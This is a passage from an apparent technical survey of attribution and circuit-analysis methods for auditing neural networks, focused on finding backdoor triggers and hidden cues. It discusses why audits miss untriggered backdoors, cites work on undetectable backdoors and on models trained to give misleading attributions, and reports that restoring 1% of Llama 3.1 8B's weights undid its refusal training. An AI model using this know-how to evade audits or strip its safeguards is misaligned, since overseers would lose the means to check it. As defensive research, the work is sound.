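Other methods do no better on the untriggered input. Shapley values with the same fixed baseline give t a score of 0 because they use only mixtures of the input and the baseline, and t is 0 in all of them. The plain gradient with respect to t is 0 because the trigger is below its threshold. LRP and DeepLIFT also give t a score of 0, even though they violate implementation invariance, because the unit that computes max(0, t − 0.5) outputs 0 at both the input and the baseline.

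### Traces in real networks

Real networks may not keep a hidden cue as separate as this example does. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, and others without it. They compared the two groups' attribution maps on images that lacked the cue. For the tag, the similarity of the IG maps was between 0.35 and 0.39 on three datasets, where 1 means identical.

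Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue, although by their own rule of thumb these figures indicate only weak similarity between the maps. But two normal networks can also produce different maps, and an auditor with a single suspect model cannot tell which differences come from a cue.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that the differences can carry information that people miss. For each cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups using IG maps from 70 models in each, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30. Chance accuracy was 50%. On images without the cue, the classifier's accuracy was 98% to 100% on one dataset; on the other, it was 84% to 90% for images of the class associated with the cue,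 but only 59% to 69% for images of other classes.

This is consistent with the derivation, because the cue had evidently also changed how the networks processed ordinary images. A backdoor designed not to affect ordinary behaviour might leave weaker traces. The method also needed many example models with the same cue, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have. IG was the only attribution method in the test, so the result does not show whether its axioms mattered.

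Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, had more success by scoring internal neurons, without triggered inputs. They used clean images to find neurons that contributed to a class the network had not predicted, then forced those neurons to fire strongly and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. A classifier trained on known models used these measurements to identify backdoored ones. With IG, the classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.95 on simple digit classifiers to 0.72 on the hardest set.

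The approach works when neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary images, unlike the silent unit in the example. Forcing them to fire is an intervention, so attribution provides only part of the evidence. Completeness does not seem to explain the success either. Gradient × activation, which generally lacks that guarantee, scored slightly higher than IG on three of the four sets of models and lower on the hardest set. Detection was close to chance, at 0.55, for backdoors that affected images from only one class.

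### What attribution can do once the trigger is present

Apart from these exceptions, an auditor who wants input attributions to expose a trigger needs an input that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make this point about every method that depends on a dataset. Even when they supplied images containing the trigger, many attribution methods were poor at locating it. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, rule out using image-specific maps to find a backdoor when nobody knows whether the trigger is in the image. They add that such maps can be misleading even when they satisfy completeness. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to use inputs containing the suspected cue and to explain the output class associated with it, which requires a fairly specific suspicion.

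Attribution is more useful after a backdoor has been triggered. *Mudjacking* (2024) describes a way to repair a backdoored model using a misclassified input and a reference input. The method scores each pixel or word by how much it affects the difference between the model's internal representations of the two inputs, then groups the high-scoring ones as the likely trigger. *MISA* (2021) applies attribution while a model is in use, when an attacker may supply the triggered input.

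Even then, the scores may understate the trigger's importance. If the trigger t works only together with an ordinary feature x, so that f = xt, then t and x each get half the credit at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), like the two necessary words in the earlier example. The trigger's share shrinks with each additional necessary feature. If the output is a product of n features that all go from 0 to 1, the average gradient for each is ∫₀¹ αⁿ⁻¹ dα = 1/n. By this calculation, also derived here, a trigger word that needs nine ordinary words around it scores 0.1, the same as each of the others, so it does not stand out.

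Integrated Hessians, the method in *Explaining Explanations*, can recover some of the missing information by applying IG to IG's own scores. It gives the pair an interaction score of ¼ in each order for f = xt, and 0 for (x + t)/2. However, it still needs the triggered input. At (1, 0), IG and Integrated Hessians both give only zeros, while the plain gradient with respect to t is 1. So a method that doesn't satisfy completeness can detect this untriggered backdoor when IG can't, though the gradient would also miss it if the backdoor had a threshold like the one in the earlier example.

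Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is often the hardest part of the audit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can make it computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Researchers have also trained models to produce misleading attributions, so an attribution map that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source.

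### When dependence on the implementation helps

LRP and DeepLIFT can distinguish networks that IG cannot, but this doesn't necessarily help an auditor find a hidden mechanism. Their scores are meant to show which inputs mattered, and the cancelling layer shows how those scores can change for unrelated reasons. A method can find a hidden mechanism only if it responds to the parts of the implementation that contain it, and violating implementation invariance makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

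Weight analysis uses the implementation more directly, by looking for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it on any input. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one such method, which needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. A backdoor must have some basis in the weights even when its trigger is absent from the auditor's inputs, so this approach avoids the problem in the first row of the table.

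In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. They found that weight analysis worked best on small models for which the auditor had a reference set, and much less well on large, complex ones, where a backdoor's statistical signature becomes insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it requires much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs.

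## Conservation and attribution to a model's internal parts

LRP scores a network's internal parts on its way back to the inputs, so it is a form of component attribution as well as feature attribution. Researchers can check an internal part's score directly by changing that part and rerunning the model.

### How LRP divides a neuron's output

A simple neuron multiplies each incoming activation aᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. LRP takes the relevance R that the neuron received from the layer above and gives each input a share in proportion to its product:

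Rᵢ = R × aᵢwᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖ

An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each of them.

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 1 and 2 through weights of 3 and −1. The products are 3 and −2, so the neuron outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP splits this into 3 and −2. These scores still sum to 1, but each is larger in size than the relevance LRP divided. The scores grow as the products come closer to cancelling. If the second weight is −1.4 instead, the neuron outputs 0.2, and LRP splits a relevance of 1 into 15 and −14.

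LRP has other rules that limit this. The γ-rule increases positive weights before computing the shares. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so the products in the original example become 6 and −2, and the scores become 1.5 and −0.5. These scores also sum to 1, so conservation doesn't show which pair is right. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.25 gives scores of 2.4 and −1.6, which sum to 0.8, so conservation no longer holds exactly. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) recommends the ε-rule where less noisy scores matter more than exact conservation.

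The scores of 3 and −2 do have a causal meaning for this neuron. Setting the activation of 1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the activation of 2 to zero raises it by 2. But many neurons pass their sum through a ReLU, so their output cannot fall below zero. In that case, setting the activation of 1 to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0, even though its score is 3.

### Measuring and estimating the effect of one part

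Activation patching measures such effects in a full model. It needs an original prompt and a patch prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. A common test uses sentences like "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". The patch prompt swaps the roles of Tom and Anna. The researcher reruns the original prompt, overwrites the activation of one part n with its value from the patch prompt, and records the change in an output measure L:

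c(n) = L(original, with n set to its patch value) − L(original)

Here L is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. Researchers usually average c(n) over many pairs of prompts.

Patching requires a separate run for every part, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass:

ĉ(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

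The method uses the gradient at the original prompt, so it assumes that the slope of L stays constant between the original activation and the patch value. It is gradient × input with the change in activation in place of the input.

The estimate fails where the gradient is near zero or changes quickly. Suppose L = min(h, 1), the function on which the plain gradient failed earlier, where h is an activation. If h goes from 2 in the original run to 0 in the patch run, the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate, but patching lowers L by 1. If h goes from 0.5 to 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2.5, but L rises by only 0.5.

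Such errors are common in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's activations separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which normalisation layers rescale before the next step uses it. Jafari and colleagues report that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, where activations are large and the rescaling makes the straight-line estimate less accurate.

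### Integrated Gradients inside a network

Averaging the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients (IG) does, is one remedy. But Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for inputs, and later researchers adapted it to internal parts in several ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these versions need not satisfy IG's original axioms.

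The IG-activations version moves one part's activation in a straight line between its patch and original values, while the other inputs to the calculation keep their values from the original prompt. In the example above, where h goes from 2 to 0, this gives the correct change of −1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result, if computed exactly, always equals the effect of patching that part, up to sign.

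Patching effects do not satisfy completeness. If two parts are both necessary, like the two trigger words in the earlier example, patching either one lowers L by 1. The two effects sum to −2, but patching both together lowers L by only 1. An attribution method therefore cannot satisfy completeness here and also match every patching effect.

Conductance preserves completeness. It moves the model's inputs along the line and, at each small step, multiplies the gradient by the change in the part's activation. IG-inputs also moves the inputs, but it multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in activation. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, an internal activation is h = x², and L = h². Conductance attributes the full change in L, which is 1, to h, while IG-inputs attributes only ⅔. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, call the IG-inputs formula technically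 incorrect but find that it agrees strongly with conductance in practice, so losing the guarantee seems to have done little harm.

### RelP and its tests against patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient ρ, the relevance that each unit of activation receives:

ĉ(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ(n)

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model, which produces the same outputs as the original but has a modified backward pass. The rules for transformers change the backward pass in up to four places:

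- In a normalisation layer, they treat the rescaling factor as a constant.
- At an activation function, they treat the ratio of output to input as a constant.
- In an attention head, they treat the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, as constants.
- At a gate, where a model multiplies two activations together, they halve the gradient.

The rule for activation functions corrects one of the errors above. For min(h, 1) at h = 2, the ratio of output to input is ½, so the estimated effect of moving h to 0 is −1, which is exact. The rule does not correct the error when h moves from 0.5 to 3, because the ratio at 0.5 is 1 and the estimate is still 2.5.

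Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Anna. The table gives the correlation with patching for four of the models, where 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the real effects.| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
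| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Small | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 Large | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Gemma2-2B | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

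RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was useless and RelP was nearly perfect. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the experiment, which matters because auditors are mostly interested in even larger models.

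The comparison with IG is closer. Jafari and colleagues used both methods to find circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. A circuit is a small set of parts that produces a behaviour. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survived when everything outside the circuit was set to its average activation. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps, and finding them took a fraction of the computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that RelP did better than ten-step IG in almost all settings, and that about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

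The two methods can also agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in the model Pythia-1B by both RelP and eight-step IG, and the two top-50 lists shared 44 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. The paper used the scores only to choose candidates, then tested them by intervention.

### Is conservation the reason for the gain?

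Jafari and colleagues left the attention rule out of their RelP implementation for every model, though they say this rule is needed to preserve conservation in attention heads. The correlation of 0.956 therefore came from a version of RelP that does not guarantee conservation. They did not run the most direct test, which would be to switch off RelP's rules one at a time.

The rule for gates shows how conservation can conflict with matching an intervention. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove that halving the gradient makes RelP complete relative to a zero baseline. For example, a gate that multiplies activations of 2 and 3 outputs 6. The ordinary gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient × input gives each activation 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each activation 3, so the total equals the output. But patching each activation separately to 1 changes the output by −3 and −4, exactly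 as the ordinary gradients predict, while the halved gradients predict −1.5 and −2.

These halved predictions sum to −3.5, but patching both activations together changes the output by −5. The completeness proof applies to the activations themselves, not to their differences from an arbitrary patch prompt. Halving every score would not affect a correlation. However, parts of a real network may influence the output through different numbers of gates, so the rule can also change their relative scores.

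The results for normalisation are more mixed. Suppose a layer divides activations of 3 and 4 by their joint length, 5, and let L be the first result, 0.6. Under the ordinary gradient, gradient × input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. The conserving rule treats the length as a constant and gives 0.6 and 0, which sum to L. Setting the 3 to zero lowers L by 0.6, as the conserving rule predicts. Setting the 4 to zero raises L to 1, an increase of 0.4. The conserving rule predicts no change here, while the ordinary gradient predicts an increase of 0.384.

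*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces a method called GIM, which also freezes the rescaling factor, but for a reason unrelated to conservation. It does so because rescaling can make up for part of a change and so hide its effect. For a similar reason, GIM makes the attention weights more even during the backward pass.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues come closest to testing conservation. They compared several sets of rules on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which methods rank a model's parts by their importance for a task. Circuits of various sizes are built by adding parts in order of rank, and the score is their average faithfulness. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

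One variant, RelP+QK, removes RelP's attention rule, so it no longer guarantees conservation. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, halves gradients within attention but keeps the ordinary gradient of the softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. This gradient does not conserve relevance. RelP+Shapley differs from AttnLRP only in using a softmax rule that does conserve it. The table gives validation scores for whole attention heads and MLPs, averaged over 12 model-task pairs.

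| Method | Rules conserve relevance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | no | 0.46 |
| RelP+Shapley | yes | 0.56 |
| RelP | yes | 0.72 |
| RelP+QK | no | 0.85 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | no | 1.30 |
| GIM | no | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | no | 1.32 |

Conservation does not predict success here. AttnLRP beat RelP+Shapley on all 12 pairings, although the two differ only in their softmax rule. RelP+Shapley's rule may have failed for a reason unrelated to conservation, since it divides by attention scores that can be close to zero. Removing RelP's attention rule raised the score on three pairings, left one unchanged and lowered eight, most of them slightly, so the average exaggerates the benefit of removing it.

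These results can be compared with the earlier correlations on GPT-2 Small, because that model has no gates and RelP+QK therefore uses the same rules there as Jafari and colleagues did. On the task of choosing between two names, RelP+QK scored 1.41. RelP with the conserving attention rule scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking.

How a method handles nonlinear layers therefore explains the gains better than conservation does. But even good handling does not always help. When Arora, Wu and colleagues scored the connections between parts of Llama 3.1 instead of the parts themselves, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, and IG-inputs had an average error of 0.10.

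### Learning a ranking by intervention

Matryoshka Attribution gives every part of the model an adjustable score, starting at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts at their values on the original prompt, and moves the rest towards their values on the patch prompt. It then measures how well the model still performs the task and adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because k keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking that has to work for both small and large circuits.

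On the same 12 pairings, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 2.06, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP and 1.30 for ten-step IG. It beat both on every pairing in the public test set. The benchmark's official ranking uses a secret test set, and Matryoshka Attribution ranks first there for connections between parts, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

The margin depends on the measure. Large circuits and very strong preferences for the right answer can both raise scores on the main measure. Arora, Acharya and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits and depends only on whether the right answer comes out ahead, not by how much. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.48 for whole parts and ten-step IG scored 0.47. For connections, the standard version scored 0.83, while IG averaged about 0.94.

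Patching each part separately, the causal measurement that attribution patching and RelP approximate, averaged only about 1.15 on the main measure, and ten-step IG did better. Parts interact, so the effect of changing one part alone does not determine which group of parts can perform the task.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply to their own method, because the method is neither complete nor linear. The total of the scores is not informative, since adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. If a model had only one part, the method would leave that part's score at zero, so linearity would require every score in an additive model to be zero.

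The point about totals is weak by itself. Subtracting the average from a set of IG scores also destroys completeness, but any test that uses the shifted scores is still based on IG, so the theorem still limits it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that their own method starts out close to this, since after one step of a simple form of training its expected scores are a centred version of IG that weights some points on the path more heavily than others.

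The difference between the two methods comes from further training. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues removed this training, the average score fell from 2.06 to 1.33, about the same as IG. This supports their other argument, that the method follows Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation by optimising for a task that the user defines. However, falling outside the theorem does not guarantee success, since random scores fall outside it too.

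Having to define a task is a serious limitation in an audit. In one experiment, Arora, Acharya and colleagues looked for the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They compared the model with a version from before its safety training and used an automatic judge that rewarded helpful answers to such requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered its score on school mathematics problems only from 81.0 to 79.5. This works well for locating a known behaviour, but an auditor looking for an unknown one would have no judge to train against.

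### Parts that back each other up

Gradient scores can rank a model's parts badly when several of them do the same job. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked each model's 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs by the size of the gradients on their weights, then compared this ranking with the accuracy lost when each part's output was replaced by its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

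In the sorting models, high gradients tended to occur in early layers, while important heads tended to be in later ones. Removing one of the overrated parts reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye concludes that these parts compensate for one another. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what would be expected from the individual results. This overstates the interaction, because it compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing one part, not with the sum of those losses. Ye's scores measure sensitivity to changes in weights and do not include a change in activation, so the result is only indirect evidence about attribution patching, RelP or IG.

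Redundancy is still a problem for all these methods, but completeness can help. In the earlier case, either of two trigger words was enough. If two internal parts play that role, patching one changes nothing because the other is enough, so an auditor who relied on single patches could miss both. The ordinary gradients are also zero, as is the score from IG-activations, which moves one part at a time. A complete method that moves both parts together gives each ½. More generally, if the parts being scored account for the whole change in output, completeness means they can't all score zero.

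### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An attribution graph shows the connections between a model's parts, which a ranking of those parts leaves out. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method. It replaced a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs using features that people can more easily interpret. A feature in one layer can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one.

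For each prompt, the method freezes the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. This makes the connections between features linear, so the graph can divide each feature's input exactly among its sources. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature, input word and error term on the other features and on the output. It also lets users set a feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes.

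The error terms hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If an MLP contributes 10 to a later calculation and the transcoder's features account for 7, an error term supplies the other 3, so the total is correct but 30% of it is unexplained. Error terms make the sums balance however poor the transcoder's imitation is, so a balanced graph is no evidence that its features capture the model's reasoning. A hidden calculation could be in an error term, or in the calculation of which words the model attends to, which the graph takes as given.

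Error terms can greatly affect a model's performance. Jafari and colleagues removed them from circuits built with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also leave part of a model's activations unexplained. Performance collapsed when they removed the residual stream's error terms, but fell less when they removed those for attention and MLPs.

Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid error terms by building graphs from the model's own neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the unstated step that Dallas is in Texas. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for the general idea of a state altered the model's top answer.

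This is good evidence that attribution followed by intervention can find a reasoning step that a model does not write down. But the model was not concealing the step, and the researchers knew what to look for because they were repeating an earlier experiment on a different model. They acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

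## Finding backdoor triggers and other hidden cues with input attributions

Input attributions are easier to read than circuits because they point to words or pixels that an auditor can see. How much they help depends on the task, and research on backdoors covers three that are easy to confuse:

- Locating: the auditor has an input that contains a trigger and wants to know which part of it is the trigger.
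- Flagging: the auditor has many inputs, a few of which contain a trigger, and wants to pick those out.
- Screening: the auditor has a model and some ordinary inputs, and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor at all.

Locating a trigger requires an input that already activates the backdoor. Screening can be done without one, so it is closer to a real audit, but a trigger that is absent from the input may not affect the attribution scores.

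### A benchmark for locating triggers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used planted backdoors to build BackX, a benchmark described in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They added a trigger pattern to a fraction of the training images and relabelled those images as a target class. On a standard set of small photographs, the resulting networks classified about 93% of clean images correctly, compared with 94% for a network without a backdoor. They assigned over 99% of triggered images to the target class. The trigger accounts for nearly all of the change in classification, so a good attribution for the target class should give the trigger's pixels the highest scores.

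The main measure is trigger recall. The researchers mark the k% of pixels with the highest scores and calculate what share of the trigger's pixels they have marked. If a trigger covers 100 pixels and the 100 top-scoring pixels include 60 of them, recall is 60%. A further test replaces the marked pixels with those from the clean original:

x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Here x̃ is the triggered image, x is the original, and S is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the attribution found the trigger, the network should stop choosing the target class. Yang and colleagues also measured how far the scores for the target class and the true class returned to their original values.

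They compared nine methods from three families.

| Family | Method | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maps | Grad-CAM | no |
| Activation maps | FullGrad | yes |
| Gradients | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | no |
| Path integrals | IG, IG-Uniform, AGI, LPI | yes |

Grad-CAM combines the activations of one internal layer into a coarse map and enlarges it to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens that map with pixel-level gradients. FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's bias terms, which gives it completeness. The last three path-integral methods are versions of IG that use other baselines or paths. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG guarantee implementation invariance, but Grad-CAM and FullGrad do not, because their scores depend on how the network's internal layers are arranged.

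The gradient and path-integral methods generally located triggers better than the activation maps. Gradients did best on the small photographs and path integrals on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues found that gradients tended to give better results and path integrals more stable ones across datasets. The two methods that located triggers best were SmoothGrad, which lacks completeness, and AGI, which has it. FullGrad also has completeness but belongs to the activation-map family, which did worst, probably because its maps are coarse.

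The handling of negative scores is further evidence that completeness was not what mattered. Gradient methods consistently did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, and path integrals also did better this way on brighter images. But ignoring signs can break completeness by changing the total (scores of 3 and −2 sum to 1, but without their signs they sum to 5), so Yang and colleagues kept the signs for path integrals in the final comparison to preserve the axioms. On the brighter images, preserving completeness seems to have made the triggers harder to find.

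The benchmark cannot show whether violating implementation invariance makes a method worse at locating triggers. Yang and colleagues left out LRP and DeepLIFT because these methods fail basic axioms, but included plain gradients, which fail completeness. They left out SHAP and LIME because of the computation required and doubts about their reliability.

### Faint triggers and trivial baselines

Yang and colleagues varied the trigger's opacity from 10% to 100% on the smaller images and found that trigger recall did not rise as the trigger became more visible. They suggest that a conspicuous trigger is easy to learn, so training does not need to adjust the network finely to respond to it. A simpler explanation is that attribution measures influence on the output, which hardly differed between faint and obvious triggers. Even the faintest trigger controlled the output in 99% of cases.

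Varying the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% also had little effect on recall. Both results suggest that an attacker cannot defeat attribution just by using a faint trigger or poisoning few examples, as long as the auditor has a triggered image.

Yang and colleagues compared attribution methods only with one another. Casper and colleagues compared 16 methods with an edge detector, a much simpler tool that finds sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the classifier. They trained image classifiers to respond to a patch covering about 8% of the picture, such as a smiley face, and measured how well each attribution map matched the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. If the trigger is a distinctive object, a map that highlights it is therefore weak evidence that the method has explained the model.

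### Trigger words in text

Triggers are easier to locate in text in one respect, since a sentence has far fewer words than an image has pixels. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes AttDef, a defence for text classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer. A second language model, ELECTRA, flags inputs with words that seem out of place. A variant of LRP then scores each word in a flagged input, and AttDef masks the highest-scoring words before BERT classifies the text again.

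Attribution therefore locates the triggers, while ELECTRA flags inputs without examining the suspect model. ELECTRA was not very selective, flagging 24% of clean sentences from film reviews and 93% of clean full-length reviews.

When the defenders could also search the poisoned training data, AttDef found 65% of the trigger words, but only 16% of the words it identified were triggers. Masking so many harmless words reduced accuracy on clean text by just 2.9 percentage points. The attack's success rate fell by 80 points on average.

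With access only to incoming text, AttDef reduced the attack success rate by 48 points. ONION, an older defence that removes words whose absence makes a sentence more natural, reduced it by 44. ONION does not use attribution or look inside the suspect model, so attribution added little on average. But AttDef worked much better than ONION on long reviews, where removing one word hardly affects how natural the text is, and much worse on a set of tweets.

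The tweet results show a possible disadvantage of conserving a total. When each triggered tweet contained three trigger words, AttDef reduced the attack's success by only 24 points, while ONION reduced it by 64. With one trigger word per tweet, the reductions were 61 and 69 points. If any one of the three words is enough to activate the backdoor, the credit may be split among them, as it was between the two trigger words in the earlier example, and all three may fall below the threshold for masking. Li and colleagues considered this explanation but mainly blamed unreliable scores for rare words, because AttDef worked against several triggers on other datasets. But using a single trigger closed most of the gap on the tweets, so splitting the credit probably mattered there.

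Their experiments do not show whether conservation helped elsewhere, since they tested only one attribution method and called for comparisons with others.

### Flagging inputs without completeness

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, used attribution for flagging as well as locating. Their defence, X-GRAAD, gives word k the score

(Aₖ − Ā) × (Gₖ / Ḡ)

where Aₖ is the attention the word receives from all the words in the text, averaged over the model's attention heads, and Gₖ is the length of the gradient for that word. Ā and Ḡ are the averages of these quantities over the text. If the highest word score exceeds a threshold set on clean text, the defence changes one or two characters of that word so that it no longer works as a trigger.

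These scores cannot satisfy completeness. If the model's final output doubled but its attention stayed the same, completeness would require the scores' total to double too. But Gₖ and Ḡ would both double, so the ratio and the scores would stay the same.

X-GRAAD nevertheless worked well in tests on three small transformers, against three kinds of attack on three datasets. On BERT, the reported attack success rate was zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. On DistilBERT it was at most 9%, and on ALBERT it reached 20% in one case and was at most 6% in the others. In a test on news articles, combining attention and gradients worked better than either alone.

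The zeros are suspiciously good, because even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes. BERT's accuracy on clean film reviews was only about 92%, so some triggered reviews should have landed in the target class by accident. The method also raises false alarms. Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores for BERT and DistilBERT, which by design flags about 5% of clean text. For ALBERT they used the 65th percentile, which flags about 35%. Altering a character or two in a harmless sentence usually does little damage, but an auditor who had to read every flagged input would waste a lot of time.

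The experiments mainly used short, rare words as triggers and did not include IG or LRP. They show that this kind of flagging doesn't require completeness, but they don't show whether completeness would improve the results. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) did use scores based on IG. It found that in BERT models with a backdoor, high scores moved from "brilliant", the meaningful word in a review, to the trigger word "entirely" when it was present.

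### Screening whole models

The neuron-based detector by Sikka and colleagues addresses screening, and its comparison of IG with gradient × activation is close to a controlled test of completeness. Gradient × activation did slightly better when a transformer made the final decision, but when a convolutional network did, each method was better on two of the four sets of models.

Most differences were 0.02 or less in AUC, which is too small to matter given the variation between test runs. The exception was the hardest set, where IG led by 0.06 with one classifier and 0.04 with the other. Those models were trained to resist adversarial attacks, which Sikka and colleagues suspect made the simpler method less effective. IG may therefore help on some models, but the benefit could come from either completeness or averaging gradients along a path.

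The type of backdoor made a bigger difference. The AUC was 0.83 for polygon-shaped triggers and 0.65 for colour filters that altered the whole image. It was 0.95 when the backdoor affected images from every class and 0.63 when it affected only two. Heavier poisoning also made backdoors easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.78 when at least 29% of the training data was poisoned and 0.62 below that. This differs from the BackX result but does not contradict it, because the poisoning rates here were much higher and the detector had to find traces of the backdoor on clean images instead of a trigger in the input.

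Training the detector also required hundreds of models with known labels, which an auditor with a single large language model does not have.

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested several ways of visualising a model on a wider range of anomalies, including backdoors. The methods could distinguish starkly abnormal models from normal ones but did poorly on subtler cases, and they often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as images containing a spurious cue. According to Reese and colleagues' review, researchers in later backdoor detection competitions had more success searching for the trigger itself.

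### Recognising a cue that nobody planted

An accurate score helps only if the auditor recognises what it shows, which is the third premise of the argument for axiomatic attribution. In the best-known success, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers that were both good at recognising horses. LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for one of them, a deep neural network, but the lower left corner of some pictures for the other, an older type of classifier.

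That corner contained a photographer's tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset of almost 10,000 images. Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

The researchers didn't know about the tag beforehand, so this is a real discovery of a hidden cue. LRP satisfies conservation, meaning that its scores add up to the output, but the discovery only required the corner to have a high score. It also depended on the cue already being in the pictures and being easy to recognise, since anyone can see that a line of text is not part of a horse.

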